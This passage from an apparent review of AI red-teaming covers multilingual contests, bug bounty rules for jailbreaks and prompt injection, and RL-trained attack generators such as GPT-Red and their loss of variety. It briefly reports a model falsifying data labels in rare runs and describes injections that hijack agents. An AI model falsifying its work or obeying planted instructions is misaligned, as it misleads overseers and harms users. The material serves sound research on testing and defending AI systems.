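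The difference of 18 percentage points is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares the shares of submissions that graders accepted, but IMDA-affiliated staff graded the English submissions, while a native speaker from each country graded those in other languages. Participants were also more fluent in their own languages than in English, and they did not use the same prompts in both. Some prompts, including the one about the neighbour, forced the model to pick an answer. IMDA acknowledges most of these problems and calls the results indicative.

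The scoring also distorted IMDA's headline finding that 86.1% of the successful exploits took only one prompt, which IMDA treats as a sign of how easily bias appears. Participants earned three points for succeeding with one prompt and only one point for succeeding with three, so they had good reason to look for failures that appeared immediately.

In January 2026, IMDA ran the contest again with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar for the first time. The subject changed from bias to whether applications built on AI would leak protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed just over an hour and 58 techniques to extract a secret from an application in English. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, one simple question was enough to extract the secret from the same application. This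 is a single case, and the participant may have learned from the English attempts if those came first. Still, a tester who had tried only English might have concluded that the application was fairly secure.

This time, each challenge's value depended on how often participants solved it. This rule can draw people away from the easy challenges that took up so much effort at DEF CON, but like the entry filter for *Humanity's Last Exam*, it rewards difficulty regardless of how dangerous the failure is. To direct effort towards the most serious risks, an organiser would have to set a value for each kind of failure in advance, as companies do when they pay for reports.

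## Paying for findings: what AI bounty programs accept and reward

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) compared the reporting rules of 264 AI vendors to find out which AI flaws companies accept from outside testers. They took the vendors from product lists by the market research company Gartner. The lists cover model developers, makers of AI applications and suppliers of tools for building AI. For each vendor, they searched bounty platforms, the web and standard security-contact files for any way to report a flaw.

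Researchers found no reporting channel for 96 vendors (36%). Another 40% ran bounty programs, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the remaining 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies, although nearly half of the model developers did.

The researchers then counted which AI flaws the policies accepted and which they refused. These are some of the results:

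| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies refusing it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a company's model) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (hostile instructions in text the system reads) | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks (getting around a model's safety training) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
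| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Piao and colleagues' summary gives 17% for hallucination, but one policy out of seven is 14%. With counts this small, one vendor changing its rules could move a percentage by ten points or more. The overall order is still believable. Vendors readily accept flaws that look like ordinary security breaches or expose their own property, but are much less willing to pay for reports about what a model tells its users.

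A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI rules in its policy but had fixed a flaw that let a prompt injection run an attacker's code. Piao and colleagues counted 115 vendors whose policies don't mention AI. A tester can report an AI flaw in one of these vendors' products, but learns whether it qualifies only after doing the work.

### Accepted flaws and recorded incidents

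Piao and colleagues compared these rules with real-world harm using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. They linked 320 incidents, up to the end of 2024, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. The researchers call these content safety problems and conclude that they account for most incidents, but the two shares add up to only 41%. About 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems.

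Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave a lot of attention to model theft and to inputs altered to make a model err, although these accounted for less than 10% of the incidents.

This doesn't prove that the vendors have their priorities wrong. The database depends on journalists and the public, who notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a stolen model. A company may also fix a security flaw quietly, and a bounty program that works should prevent some incidents of the kind it covers. The 41% and the 5% aren't directly comparable either, since one is a share of incidents and the other a share of vendors. A few companies account for many of the incidents, so their rules matter more than the average vendor's. OpenAI alone received about a fifth of the company mentions, and at the time it refused to pay for reports about the content of its models' answers.

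### OpenAI's public program and the 50% rule

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that could cause harm but are not conventional security flaws. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's confidential information, and ways to evade account restrictions or bans, but excludes jailbreaks. The categories for leaks and account evasion mainly protect the company and its platform.

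Under one rule, an attack that uses third-party text to hijack a user's agent, such as instructions planted on a web page, must work at least 50% of the time to qualify.

Suppose a planted instruction hijacks one in every 1,000 agents that read it. If a million agents read the page, it hijacks about 1,000 of them. A second instruction works half the time, but only 200 agents read its page, so it hijacks about 100. The 50% rule accepts only the second instruction, even though the first hijacks ten times as many agents.

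The rule makes more sense when testers can improve their attacks. Someone with a weak hijack can reword it until it works reliably, and OpenAI's engineers then receive a report they can reproduce. But some failures have no attacker. If an agent deletes the wrong files once in 1,000 ordinary tasks, the tester can't raise that rate without changing the task, and the low rate is part of the finding. Apollo Research found a failure of this kind in GPT-6 Astra, which falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs.

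OpenAI's announcement sets no minimum reproduction rate for harmful actions that don't involve hijacking, and requires only that the harm be plausible and material. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty program*, the program's general rules require every issue to be consistently reproducible.

The detailed terms are less strict. According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum from mid-2026, OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits if the result is still high impact", but the tester must show that the result is not a "one-off fluke". The post applies the 50% threshold to every submission, whereas OpenAI's announcement applies it only to hijacks by third-party text. A rare but serious failure may therefore qualify, at least if it doesn't involve a hijack. For a rare hijack,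 the threshold seems to conflict with the rule accepting probabilistic exploits, and the reviewer probably decides.

Proving a failure is still hard. To show that it isn't a fluke, a tester needs to see it at least twice. By the same arithmetic as in the first section, a tester needs about 4,700 tries for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-1,000 failure at least twice. At one minute per try, that is about 79 hours of running time.

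The pay may not justify this. SecurityWeek reported a maximum of $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues. According to the forum post, the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the program's minimum. That comes to about $3 an hour for those 79 hours. A tester could automate the tries but would still have to pay for the computing and risk rejection.

The program had rewarded six flaws between July 2025, several months before its public launch, and the time of the post. OpenAI's older security program rewarded 409 between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. The critic thinks the most likely explanation for the low number is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but also suggests that few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may be reluctant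 to pay. The number of rewards can't show which explanation is right. Testers report their successes but not the thousands of unsuccessful attempts, so a small number of rewards doesn't put an upper limit on how often the systems fail.

### One method for every question: the biology bounties

OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five biology safety questions. The prompt had to work from a new conversation without triggering moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing program and raised the reward to $50,000.

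This rule selects for methods that work across a range of questions. If a method has a 90% chance of succeeding on each question independently, it clears all five in a single pass 59% of the time. At 50% per question, it does so 3% of the time. At one in 1,000, the chance is one in a thousand trillion.

If testers could try each question 1,000 times, the one-in-1,000 method would have a 63% chance of answering any given question and about a 10% chance of answering all five. OpenAI's listing doesn't specify whether testers may retry.

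A method that reliably unlocks one dangerous answer but fails on the other four also misses the main prize, though OpenAI may give a smaller award for a partial win. A tester who needs a different prompt for each question misses the main prize too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) had offered $10,000 for unlocking all ten of its biology and chemistry answers with multiple prompts. The 2026 listing dropped this prize, reduced the questions to five and covered only biology. It also covered only the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

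Paying most for a universal method makes sense because someone trying to build a weapon would probably need many answers, and a method that works for all of them would help more than one that works on a single question. But the forum post points out that an attacker may need only one success. Someone who already has most of the knowledge might be missing a single step.

Anthropic uses a similar test. Its 2024 *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for a new jailbreak that got the model to answer a set number of harmful questions, with particular attention to weapons and cybersecurity. Participants tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. The maximum had risen to $25,000 by 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and to $35,000 in 2026 for a set of biological questions, according to the forum post.

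Google's terms are closer to those of OpenAI's public program. According to the post's summary, Google pays up to $20,000 and gives the highest priority to cases where AI systems take harmful actions or leak sensitive data. The amount also depends on the product, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. This roughly accounts for how many people a failure would reach. Google doesn't pay for hallucinations or for jailbreaks that produce forbidden content, though it may accept other kinds of abuse at its discretion.

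All three companies therefore concentrate on agents that attackers can turn against users, or on a small set of questions about catastrophic risks. Even a chatbot that always gave worse medical advice to one ethnic group would fit poorly into any of these programs.

### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Every report takes up the company's time because someone has to triage it, which means reading it, trying to reproduce it and deciding what it is worth. Rare failures take much longer to triage. If a tester claims that a hijack works half the time, five tries give a reviewer a 97% chance of seeing it. For a one-in-1,000 failure, similar confidence takes about 3,000 tries.

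AI has added to the load by making reports easy to write. *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem* (Garland, 2026) reports that Google suspended payments for flaws in its open-source software because the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid. The program had paid up to $31,337 for a serious flaw. Google plans to announce its next steps in early 2027.

The forum post suggests that language models could do some of the triage. Apollo ran one task 10,000 times, so OpenAI could probably also run thousands of tries to check a serious report. But it can't do this for every report, and a model that grades submissions could reject an unfamiliar failure because it looks like a mistake. It would be cheaper to ask testers for complete logs of their attempts and retest only the claims that would be serious if true.

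Companies also argue that some flaws can't be fixed one at a time. When OpenAI launched its security bounty, Bugcrowd, which hosts it, said that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI kept part of this reasoning in its 2026 program. It may reward a flaw outside the listed categories, but only if the flaw opens a direct path to user harm and there are discrete steps to remedy it.

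This condition is reasonable for a program meant to get flaws fixed, but it excludes findings that could inform other decisions. A company might respond to an unfixable flaw by delaying a release, limiting who can use a feature or changing how it trains the next model. The forum post makes this point about flaws that would help someone develop powerful weapons, where the right response might be to withdraw the model temporarily.

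When vendors refused certain AI flaws, their most common reason was that nobody had shown enough impact. Piao and colleagues counted eight vendors that gave this reason, while only two said that no patch was possible. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five objected that the flaws were hard to reproduce, and four said that the risk was low. Google, for instance, argued that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it. That argument is convincing when a user gets a chatbot to swear, but not when the answer helps that user hurt somebody else.

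Secrecy is a further constraint. OpenAI vets applicants and requires them to keep all prompts and results confidential, probably because a working method for getting dangerous biological information is itself hazardous. Receiving a report can also be risky. Child safety specialists who advised on *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) warned that an open reporting form could lead people to pass on illegal images.

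Confidentiality has drawbacks too. TechTarget noted in 2023 that security researchers had long resented confidentiality agreements, which deny them credit and let companies fix flaws without telling anyone. Confidentiality also keeps other developers from learning about a method that may work on their models. And refusing to pay for jailbreaks doesn't keep them secret, since people already post them on social media.

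Several critics would separate reporting from payment. Piao and colleagues don't ask vendors to pay for content safety problems, but want them to collect reports and track the trends. Longpre and colleagues reviewed 12 reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found that researchers often didn't know where to report a flaw or whether it was in scope. Their form accepts every kind of flaw, uses a few questions to classify it, and can send the same report to several organisations.

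This would help people who come across a failure by accident. It does less for risks that take weeks of unpaid searching.

### What happened when Google raised its prices

OpenAI's security program now pays a base reward of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical flaw, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The maximum reported for its safety program at launch was $7,500, less than a tenth of that.

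A change at Google gives some idea of how much such differences matter. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main bug bounty from $31,337 to $101,010. The increase applied mostly to Tier 0, the systems where a flaw would have global consequences, while rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They work at Google, which gave them access to its internal records.

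They counted only confirmed vulnerabilities, merged duplicates, and left out bugs from special events and grants. For comparison, they used two other Google programs whose posted rewards hadn't changed. They also calculated an elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward goes with twice as many bugs.

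| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 0.24 | 0.08 to 0.58 |
| Exceptional reports ("high merit") | 1.5 | 4.7 | 1.34 | 0.36 to 5.39 |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 |

The Tier 0 counts, about six bugs in the first 18 months and 20 in the next six months, are calculated from the study's other figures. The increase is striking, but the interval for the elasticity is very wide because six bugs are a small base, so it would be a mistake to expect seven times the response from every price rise.

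Wang and colleagues also tested whether monthly bug counts jumped in July 2024, beyond any existing trend. The monthly count of Tier 0 bugs jumped by an estimated 2.3. The estimated jump in the monthly total was ten, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of eight to a rise of 28, so the evidence that higher rewards increased the total is weak. Google also launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October, and the overall increase disappeared when the researchers removed cloud bugs from the data. The increases in Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports remained.

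The evidence that testers shifted their attention is better. Tier 2's share of the bugs fell by about half. Its count dropped from roughly ten a month to seven, while counts in the better-paid tiers rose. Experienced testers contributed more of the Tier 0 bugs than before. The number of newcomers hardly changed, but a few of them were unusually productive.

The results for severity are less encouraging. The average reward for high-severity bugs more than tripled, but their elasticity was barely higher than that of all bugs, and their share of the total did not rise significantly. Severity measures how bad an attack is, whereas tier depends on which system the bug affects. Testers appear to have moved towards the systems with the highest posted rewards without finding a much larger proportion of severe flaws.

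### How far this carries over to AI flaws

These were ordinary software bugs, which engineers can usually reproduce and repair. The general lesson probably still applies to AI, because people who look for flaws to earn money have the same reason to compare rewards whatever kind of flaw they look for. But the elasticities are a poor guide to what would happen if OpenAI doubled its reward for a failure such as harmful advice that appears once in 1,000 conversations. A larger reward would make the search more worthwhile, but it wouldn't make the failure easier to reproduce, so under a strict reproducibility rule a report of it might never earn the reward.

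Testers' skills may also limit how many respond to a higher bounty. Very few testers in the study moved between Google's programs, which cover different software. If so few switch between kinds of software, a higher biology bounty probably won't attract many people who currently look for stolen passwords. OpenAI also vets testers, so some who respond to the $50,000 reward won't get in.

AI tools have changed the market since 2024. Wang and colleagues ended their main analysis in December 2024 partly to avoid the effects of these tools. One of their two comparison programs was the open-source bounty that Google later suspended because it received so many invalid reports. Raising bounties today could bring more serious findings, but also far more text for reviewers to read.

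A company that wanted reports of rare failures could pay for part of the search as well as the result, such as the cost of several thousand runs on a neglected risk. It could also set rewards by expected harm, so a severe one-in-1,000 failure could earn more than a reliable but trivial one. Either way, someone at the company would have to name the risk first. Discretionary clauses like Google's allow rewards for unexpected findings, but a tester can't know how much such a finding will earn until the work is done.

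## Attack generators trained on success: OpenAI's GPT-Red and a study of lost variety

Bounty programs pay people for attacks that work. A developer can similarly train a language model to attack other models by rewarding it for each success. The trained model can write far more attacks than any team of people, but it tends to converge on a few kinds.

### How a model learns to attack

The training method is reinforcement learning, usually with three models. An attacker writes attacks, a defender replies to them, and a judge decides whether each reply contains the unwanted behaviour. The attacker receives a target, such as a harmful request that the defender should refuse, and writes a batch of attempts. Training then makes the attacker more likely to write text like the attempts that succeeded and less likely to write text like those that failed. This cycle repeats many times.

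A common version of the method, group relative policy optimisation, scores each attempt by subtracting the batch's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1 each, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success scores 1.73 and each failure −0.58. The four successes get the same score whether they use four different approaches or all use the same one.

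Now suppose approach A works 60% of the time and approach B, which exploits a different weakness, works 40% of the time. An attacker that splits its attempts evenly succeeds half the time, while one that always uses A succeeds 60% of the time. A reward for success alone therefore favours dropping B, which leaves the tester unaware of the second weakness.

*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the attacker nearly always writes a single high-scoring attack. It proposes training the attacker to write each attack in proportion to the reward it earns. In the example, that would mean using A for 60% of attempts and B for 40%, which gives a success rate of 52%, eight percentage points lower than using A alone.

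### GPT-Red and the fixed list of scenarios

OpenAI's GPT-Red, which mainly produces prompt injections, is the largest published example of this kind of training. It started from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, 2026).

In each exercise, the training software picks a task for the defender, a place where GPT-Red may insert material, and a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version. It gets no reward if automated checks find that the attack breaks the rules, for example by changing something a real attacker couldn't reach. Otherwise, it gets a reward for achieving the goal, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models learn from the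 result, so an attack that works at first may later fail, and GPT-Red then has to find another.

OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, *GPT‑Red*, compares the model of that name with people on a copy of a 2025 prompt-injection competition. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Part of that lead comes from testing draft attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5, which lacks GPT-Red's training, roughly matched the human testers when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test drafts. GPT-Red did better still, so the training evidently helped too.

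But every scenario and goal was on the list before GPT-Red began. The 84% is good evidence that GPT-Red can attack the items on a list, but not that it would choose a good one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red misses. The question about Oklahoma history at DEF CON, for instance, came from a participant's own concerns. GPT-Red receives its goal at the start of each exercise and is not rewarded for finding others.

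OpenAI's other tests had the same limit. When GPT-Red attacked an AI-run vending machine in the company's office, OpenAI set the three objectives, which included changing a price and cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red achieved all three. In another test, GPT-Red could choose which of ten tasks to attack next, but all ten were about stealing data.

The training exercises also follow OpenAI's priorities. Wallace and colleagues built most of them by converting tasks the company already used to train its products. They report less training on images, multi-message attacks and attempts to obtain forbidden content. Longer conversations were also a gap for most of the dataset builders whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed.

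### Several defenders instead of one

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Attackers trained against a defender that did not learn were also more likely to use a narrow range of attacks, and they did worse against models they had not trained against.

To counter this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders, especially ones that were good at resisting different kinds of attack. If one defender resists attack A and another resists attack B, an attacker that uses only A will fail against the first. The attacker gets more reward by testing each defender for its particular weakness.

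Wallace and colleagues checked this with an early version trained against nine fixed defenders. They tried the attacks it found against each defender on the other eight. Many did not work on those, so the attacker was evidently adapting to its opponent. This is evidence that it had more than one approach, but it doesn't show how many it had against any single model. After reading the finished GPT-Red's attacks, they report strong variety but give no count of distinct approaches. They also found that examples or general guidance could easily steer its attacks, so the instructions people write may affect variety.

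Variety matters for defence because OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI, when GPT-Red puts its injections directly into the chat, they succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol just 0.05% of the time. Wallace and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 against attacks hidden in other material, using some strong attacks, datasets and a whole area of work that they had kept out of training. Its resistance in these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%. Gray Swan also hijacked GPT-5.6 Sol fairly often in the outside test described earlier. These tests differ too much to compare directly, but the 0.05% clearly shouldn't be read as the model's failure rate against attackers in general.

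### Three training runs with a measure of variety

Researchers at Microsoft have studied the narrowing in more detail on smaller models. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained attackers that succeeded on about 90% of targets against GPT-4.1, but training drew the attackers towards a narrow set of approaches. They also trained a defender alongside an attacker. The defender gave harmful answers to 4.7% of the prompts in one benchmark and 24% in another, whose prompts were unlike the attacker's. The researchers suspect that the narrow attacks were the reason for the difference.

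In November, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced and measured the narrowing. Tava, who also works at Microsoft, used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the attacker and Microsoft's smaller Phi-4-mini as the defender. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and was rewarded only for attacks that succeeded. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on the successful attacks. Tava did three runs with different random choices, each with 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates. Together, the runs produced 110,592 training attacks.

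After every attacker update, Tava also had the attacker write eight attacks on each of 26 other requests. A separate program turned each attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar content close together. Tava then calculated the average distance between attacks on the same request and compared it with the distance for the untrained attacker:

retained variety = sum of the average distances after training / sum of the average distances before training

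Suppose there are two requests and three attacks on each. For the first request, the distances between pairs of the untrained model's attacks are 0.20, 0.22 and 0.24, an average of 0.22. After training, they are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.18, an average of 0.14. If the average for the second request falls from 0.24 to 0.15, the retained variety is (0.14 + 0.15) / (0.22 + 0.24), or 0.63. These distances are invented, but the real ones were similar. In the second run, the average fell from 0.228 to 0.137 by the last update, which gives 0.60.

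Tava drew a fresh set of attacks for the final check:

| Run | Retained variety (95% interval) | Retained variety, adjusted for attack length | Success on the first attempt, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.70) | 0.71 | 4%, then 85% |
| 2 | 0.61 (0.54 to 0.68) | 0.68 | 0%, then 58% |
| 3 | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.70) | 0.72 | 0%, then 77% |

After the last update, all three attackers could break through on each of the 26 requests within eight attempts. Someone who looked only at success rates would have concluded that the attackers kept improving.

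The narrowing took time to appear. Variety rose at first in two of the three runs, reaching 1.41 times its starting level in one and 1.66 times in the other. A third of the way through training, variety in the three runs was 1.08, 0.84 and 0.79 times its starting level. A developer who checked variety only once, early in training, could easily have concluded that there was no problem.

The successful attacks became less varied over training, but the attackers did not converge on a single attack. Tava used software to sort the successful attacks into seven broad approaches. One approach grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. In the final update it accounted for 79% of successes in the first run but only 32% in the third, where three other approaches were still common. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

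Some of the measured loss comes from longer attacks. The attacks grew to between 1.2 and 2.1 times their original length, and long attacks tended to have closer embeddings even before training. Comparing attacks of similar length raises the estimate of retained variety to around 0.7, which is still a loss. However, the intervals for these adjusted figures extend above 0.75, Tava's preset threshold for a clear reduction.

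The decision to stop training also makes the result look more certain than it is. Tava stopped partly for budget reasons, after seeing that all three runs had fallen below 0.75. Variety had been fluctuating, so stopping at a favourable point can make the intervals too optimistic. All three runs used the same 26 requests, one judge and one program for calculating embeddings, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The models are also much smaller than GPT-Red, so the figure of 0.63 may not apply to larger systems. The study is still good evidence that variety can fall unnoticed while success rises.

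### Where the narrowing starts

The defender might have caused the narrowing by learning to block some approaches and leaving the attacker with fewer that worked. To test this, Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, compared three versions of the training, with one run of each:

| Version | Retained variety after 12 updates | Retained variety after 24 updates | Share of attacks that succeeded after 24 updates |
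|---|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps learning | 0.891 | 0.552 | 84% |
| Defender stays fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 | 67% |
| Defender keeps learning, attacker's learning rate halved | 0.995 | 0.705 | 53% |

Variety fell even when the defender never changed, so a learning defender can't be the only cause. Letting the defender learn seems to have delayed the loss without preventing it. Halving the learning rate preserved more variety, but the resulting attacks succeeded less often.

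The reward is a more likely cause. Tava reexamined the three earlier runs and found that, at all 72 updates, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set of attacks. Training on success therefore pulled the attacker towards attacks that were already less varied.

In the run where the defender kept learning, one opening came to dominate the attacks while having only a small advantage over the rest. Tava tracked the most common four-word opening, which appeared in 7% to 16% of training attacks around updates 7 to 11 and in 83% to 88% by the last four updates. Over the final six updates, attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. As in the example of A and B, the attacker had almost stopped writing the alternatives even though they still worked about half the time.

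Tava didn't change the reward or measure whether each update made particular attacks more likely, so the causal link remains untested. Each version was run only once, so chance could explain some of the differences. The first two versions had identical settings for the first two updates, yet their retained variety already differed by 0.16. Each version also had only one defender, so the comparison can't show whether OpenAI's use of several defenders would have kept the attacks more varied.

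### New words for the same approach

Tava also compared the attacks' wording by counting shared three-word sequences. On this measure, variety stayed within 4% of its starting level in all three versions, although the embeddings showed a large loss. Attacks can differ in wording but be similar in substance, just as a hundred exam questions can use different names and numbers but all test long division. Attacks on the same request shared few three-word sequences from the beginning, so the measure had little room to register a change.

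This limits how much it helps to reward randomness in the attacker's choice of words, which is the obvious remedy. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways of keeping that choice random. One made the attacks somewhat more varied on automated measures but lowered the success rate from 84% to 73%. When the researchers read a sample, they found that most of the new variety was in the setting of the request, while the underlying approach stayed the same. The other left both success and variety almost unchanged.

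Such repetition can also weaken the defence developers build from the attacks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two attack generators that already received bonuses for varied text. Against one small model, the first generator succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 training tasks and the second on 33%. The researchers then trained a copy of the model on each set of successful attacks and tested both copies with attacks neither had seen. The strongest of these worked on 47.5% of tasks against the copy trained on the more successful generator's attacks, and on 27.5% against the other copy.

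He and colleagues found the same direction of effect in three of four comparisons, but each test used only 40 tasks. In all but one of the comparisons, including the one that went the other way, the results differ by only one or two tasks. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a single pair of models. It is enough to show that more successful attacks don't guarantee a better-defended model, but not that they usually make the model's defenses worse.

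### Rewards for something new

A more direct remedy is to reward the attacker for novelty as well as success. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a novelty reward that shrinks as the attacker repeats itself. The paper's two measures of novelty compare the text of the attacks, so an attacker may be able to earn the reward by rewording earlier attacks.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming* (2024) separates the choice of goal from the choice of method. A language model first generates a varied set of goals, and the attacker then learns to achieve them, with an extra reward for attacks that differ in style from its past attempts. This made the attacks more varied with little loss of success, though the results depended heavily on the training setup. The separation is valuable because new goals can extend testing to more risks, while new methods only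 test the existing goals more thoroughly. But a model that proposes goals may favour familiar harms, so someone still needs to compare its proposals with an independent list.

He and colleagues reward new approaches instead of new text. A language model describes how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software condenses these descriptions into a dictionary of approaches, and a second grader scores from 0 to 1 how fully the dictionary explains each new attack. The extra reward is:

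success × (1 − explanation score)

A successful attack with an explanation score of 0.9 earns an extra 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns an extra 0.8. A failed attack earns nothing, so the attacker gains nothing by writing nonsense. The researchers rebuild the dictionary regularly so that the attacker can't keep earning the extra reward by repeating one new approach, and they keep the old entries so that it can't earn that reward again by returning to an old approach.

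He and colleagues tested how well each generator's approaches explained a separate set of attacks. Their own generator scored about 0.60 and 0.77 on two models, while one of the older generators levelled off at 0.20 and 0.35. They used the same kind of score to reward their generator during training and to evaluate it, which may favour their method. Between 0% and 10% of the strong attacks in one benchmark succeeded against models that they trained on the new attacks, but they had also changed how they trained those models to resist attacks.

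Their reward doesn't depend on a fixed list of approaches, so an approach that nobody expected can still earn it. But the reward can't add a new risk category, because the 560 tasks stay the same.

### Keeping the best attack in every cell

Quality-diversity search deals with categories directly. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) traces the idea to Novelty Search in 2011, which looks for behaviour unlike anything it has already found, and MAP-Elites in 2015, which divides the possibilities into a grid and keeps the best example in each cell. The paper names Rainbow Teaming (2024) as a version for language models.

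For red teaming, the rows of the grid might be risk categories and the columns styles of attack. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) uses 14 categories and 11 styles, giving 154 cells. The search changes an existing attack, tests the new version and works out which cell it belongs in. The new attack goes in if the cell is empty or if it is stronger than the attack already there, which it then replaces.

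Suppose the search finds two attacks for the same cell, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, and a third for an empty cell, scoring 0.3. It keeps the first and third attacks. An attacker rewarded only for success would move away from the third, but this search keeps it as a starting point for better ones. The tester can also see from the empty cells where the search has found nothing.

A method can fill many cells without finding many failures, because an attack that doesn't work can still fill a cell. *Manifold of Failure* (2026) compared MAP-Elites with a method that repeatedly refines its attacks. On one model, the refinement method filled 395 cells and MAP-Elites filled 227. But MAP-Elites found clear failures in 146 cells, twice as many as the refinement method's 73.

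Filled cells can also hide repetition, since one approach, lightly reworded for each risk category, could fill an entire column. *T-MAP* (2026), which applies the grid method to AI agents, warns that coverage of the grid "is not a definitive measure of true diversity" and measures the variety of the text separately. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups attacks by the similarity of their text instead of using a grid. This removes the need for a list of categories, but probably makes it easier to mistake a rewording for a new kind of attack.

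A grid's biggest limit is that somebody has to choose its rows and columns. *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies attacks on models that grade step-by-step reasoning, acknowledges that new kinds of attack may lie outside its five-by-five grid. Two attacks in the same cell may also differ in important ways, and the search keeps only one. In the first section's example, a search that filled every cell for categories A to D would show full coverage but could not find the failure in E, which nobody had listed.

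Testers can make such omissions less likely by taking the grid's rows from an outside list, much as Alexander and colleagues took everyday activities from a government survey. If the rows were the 22 items in the EU's Code of Practice, self-replication and evading human oversight would each have a row, and the tester could see whether those rows stayed empty.

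## Changing only the instructions: an experiment with 22,500 automated attacks

A person usually has to tell an attack generator what to look for before it writes anything. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much those instructions matter by rewriting them while keeping the attacking model and its method the same. The attacking model was not trained on its successes, so the loss of variety seen in attackers trained that way can't explain the results.

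### What 228 exercises told their testers

The researchers first collected 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 were automated. They found that the instructions differed on 13 dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how narrowly it names the risk, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The other nine cover the testers' expertise, the system they attack, what they may do, their role, how success is judged, the format of reports, limits on time or queries, whether testers work simultaneously, and incentives.

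Each dimension varies widely. Some organisers just told people to make the AI behave badly, while others named a risk and listed its subcategories. One automated method used a single line of instructions and another used more than 500 words. Human testers had between 30 minutes and two weeks.

Instructions for human testers tended to name a particular field, such as healthcare, and to limit what testers could do. Instructions for AI attackers more often covered harm in general, and commonly included a statement that no legal or ethical rules applied, perhaps to keep the attacker from refusing. An AI attacker told only to produce something "unethical, illegal, or dangerous" has to choose the subject itself, so the risks it tests may depend on its habits.

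Many organisers disclose too little for anyone to check this. Some publish their instructions in full, but others withhold them to prevent misuse, or report that they did red teaming without describing the instructions.

### Five texts rewritten 45 ways

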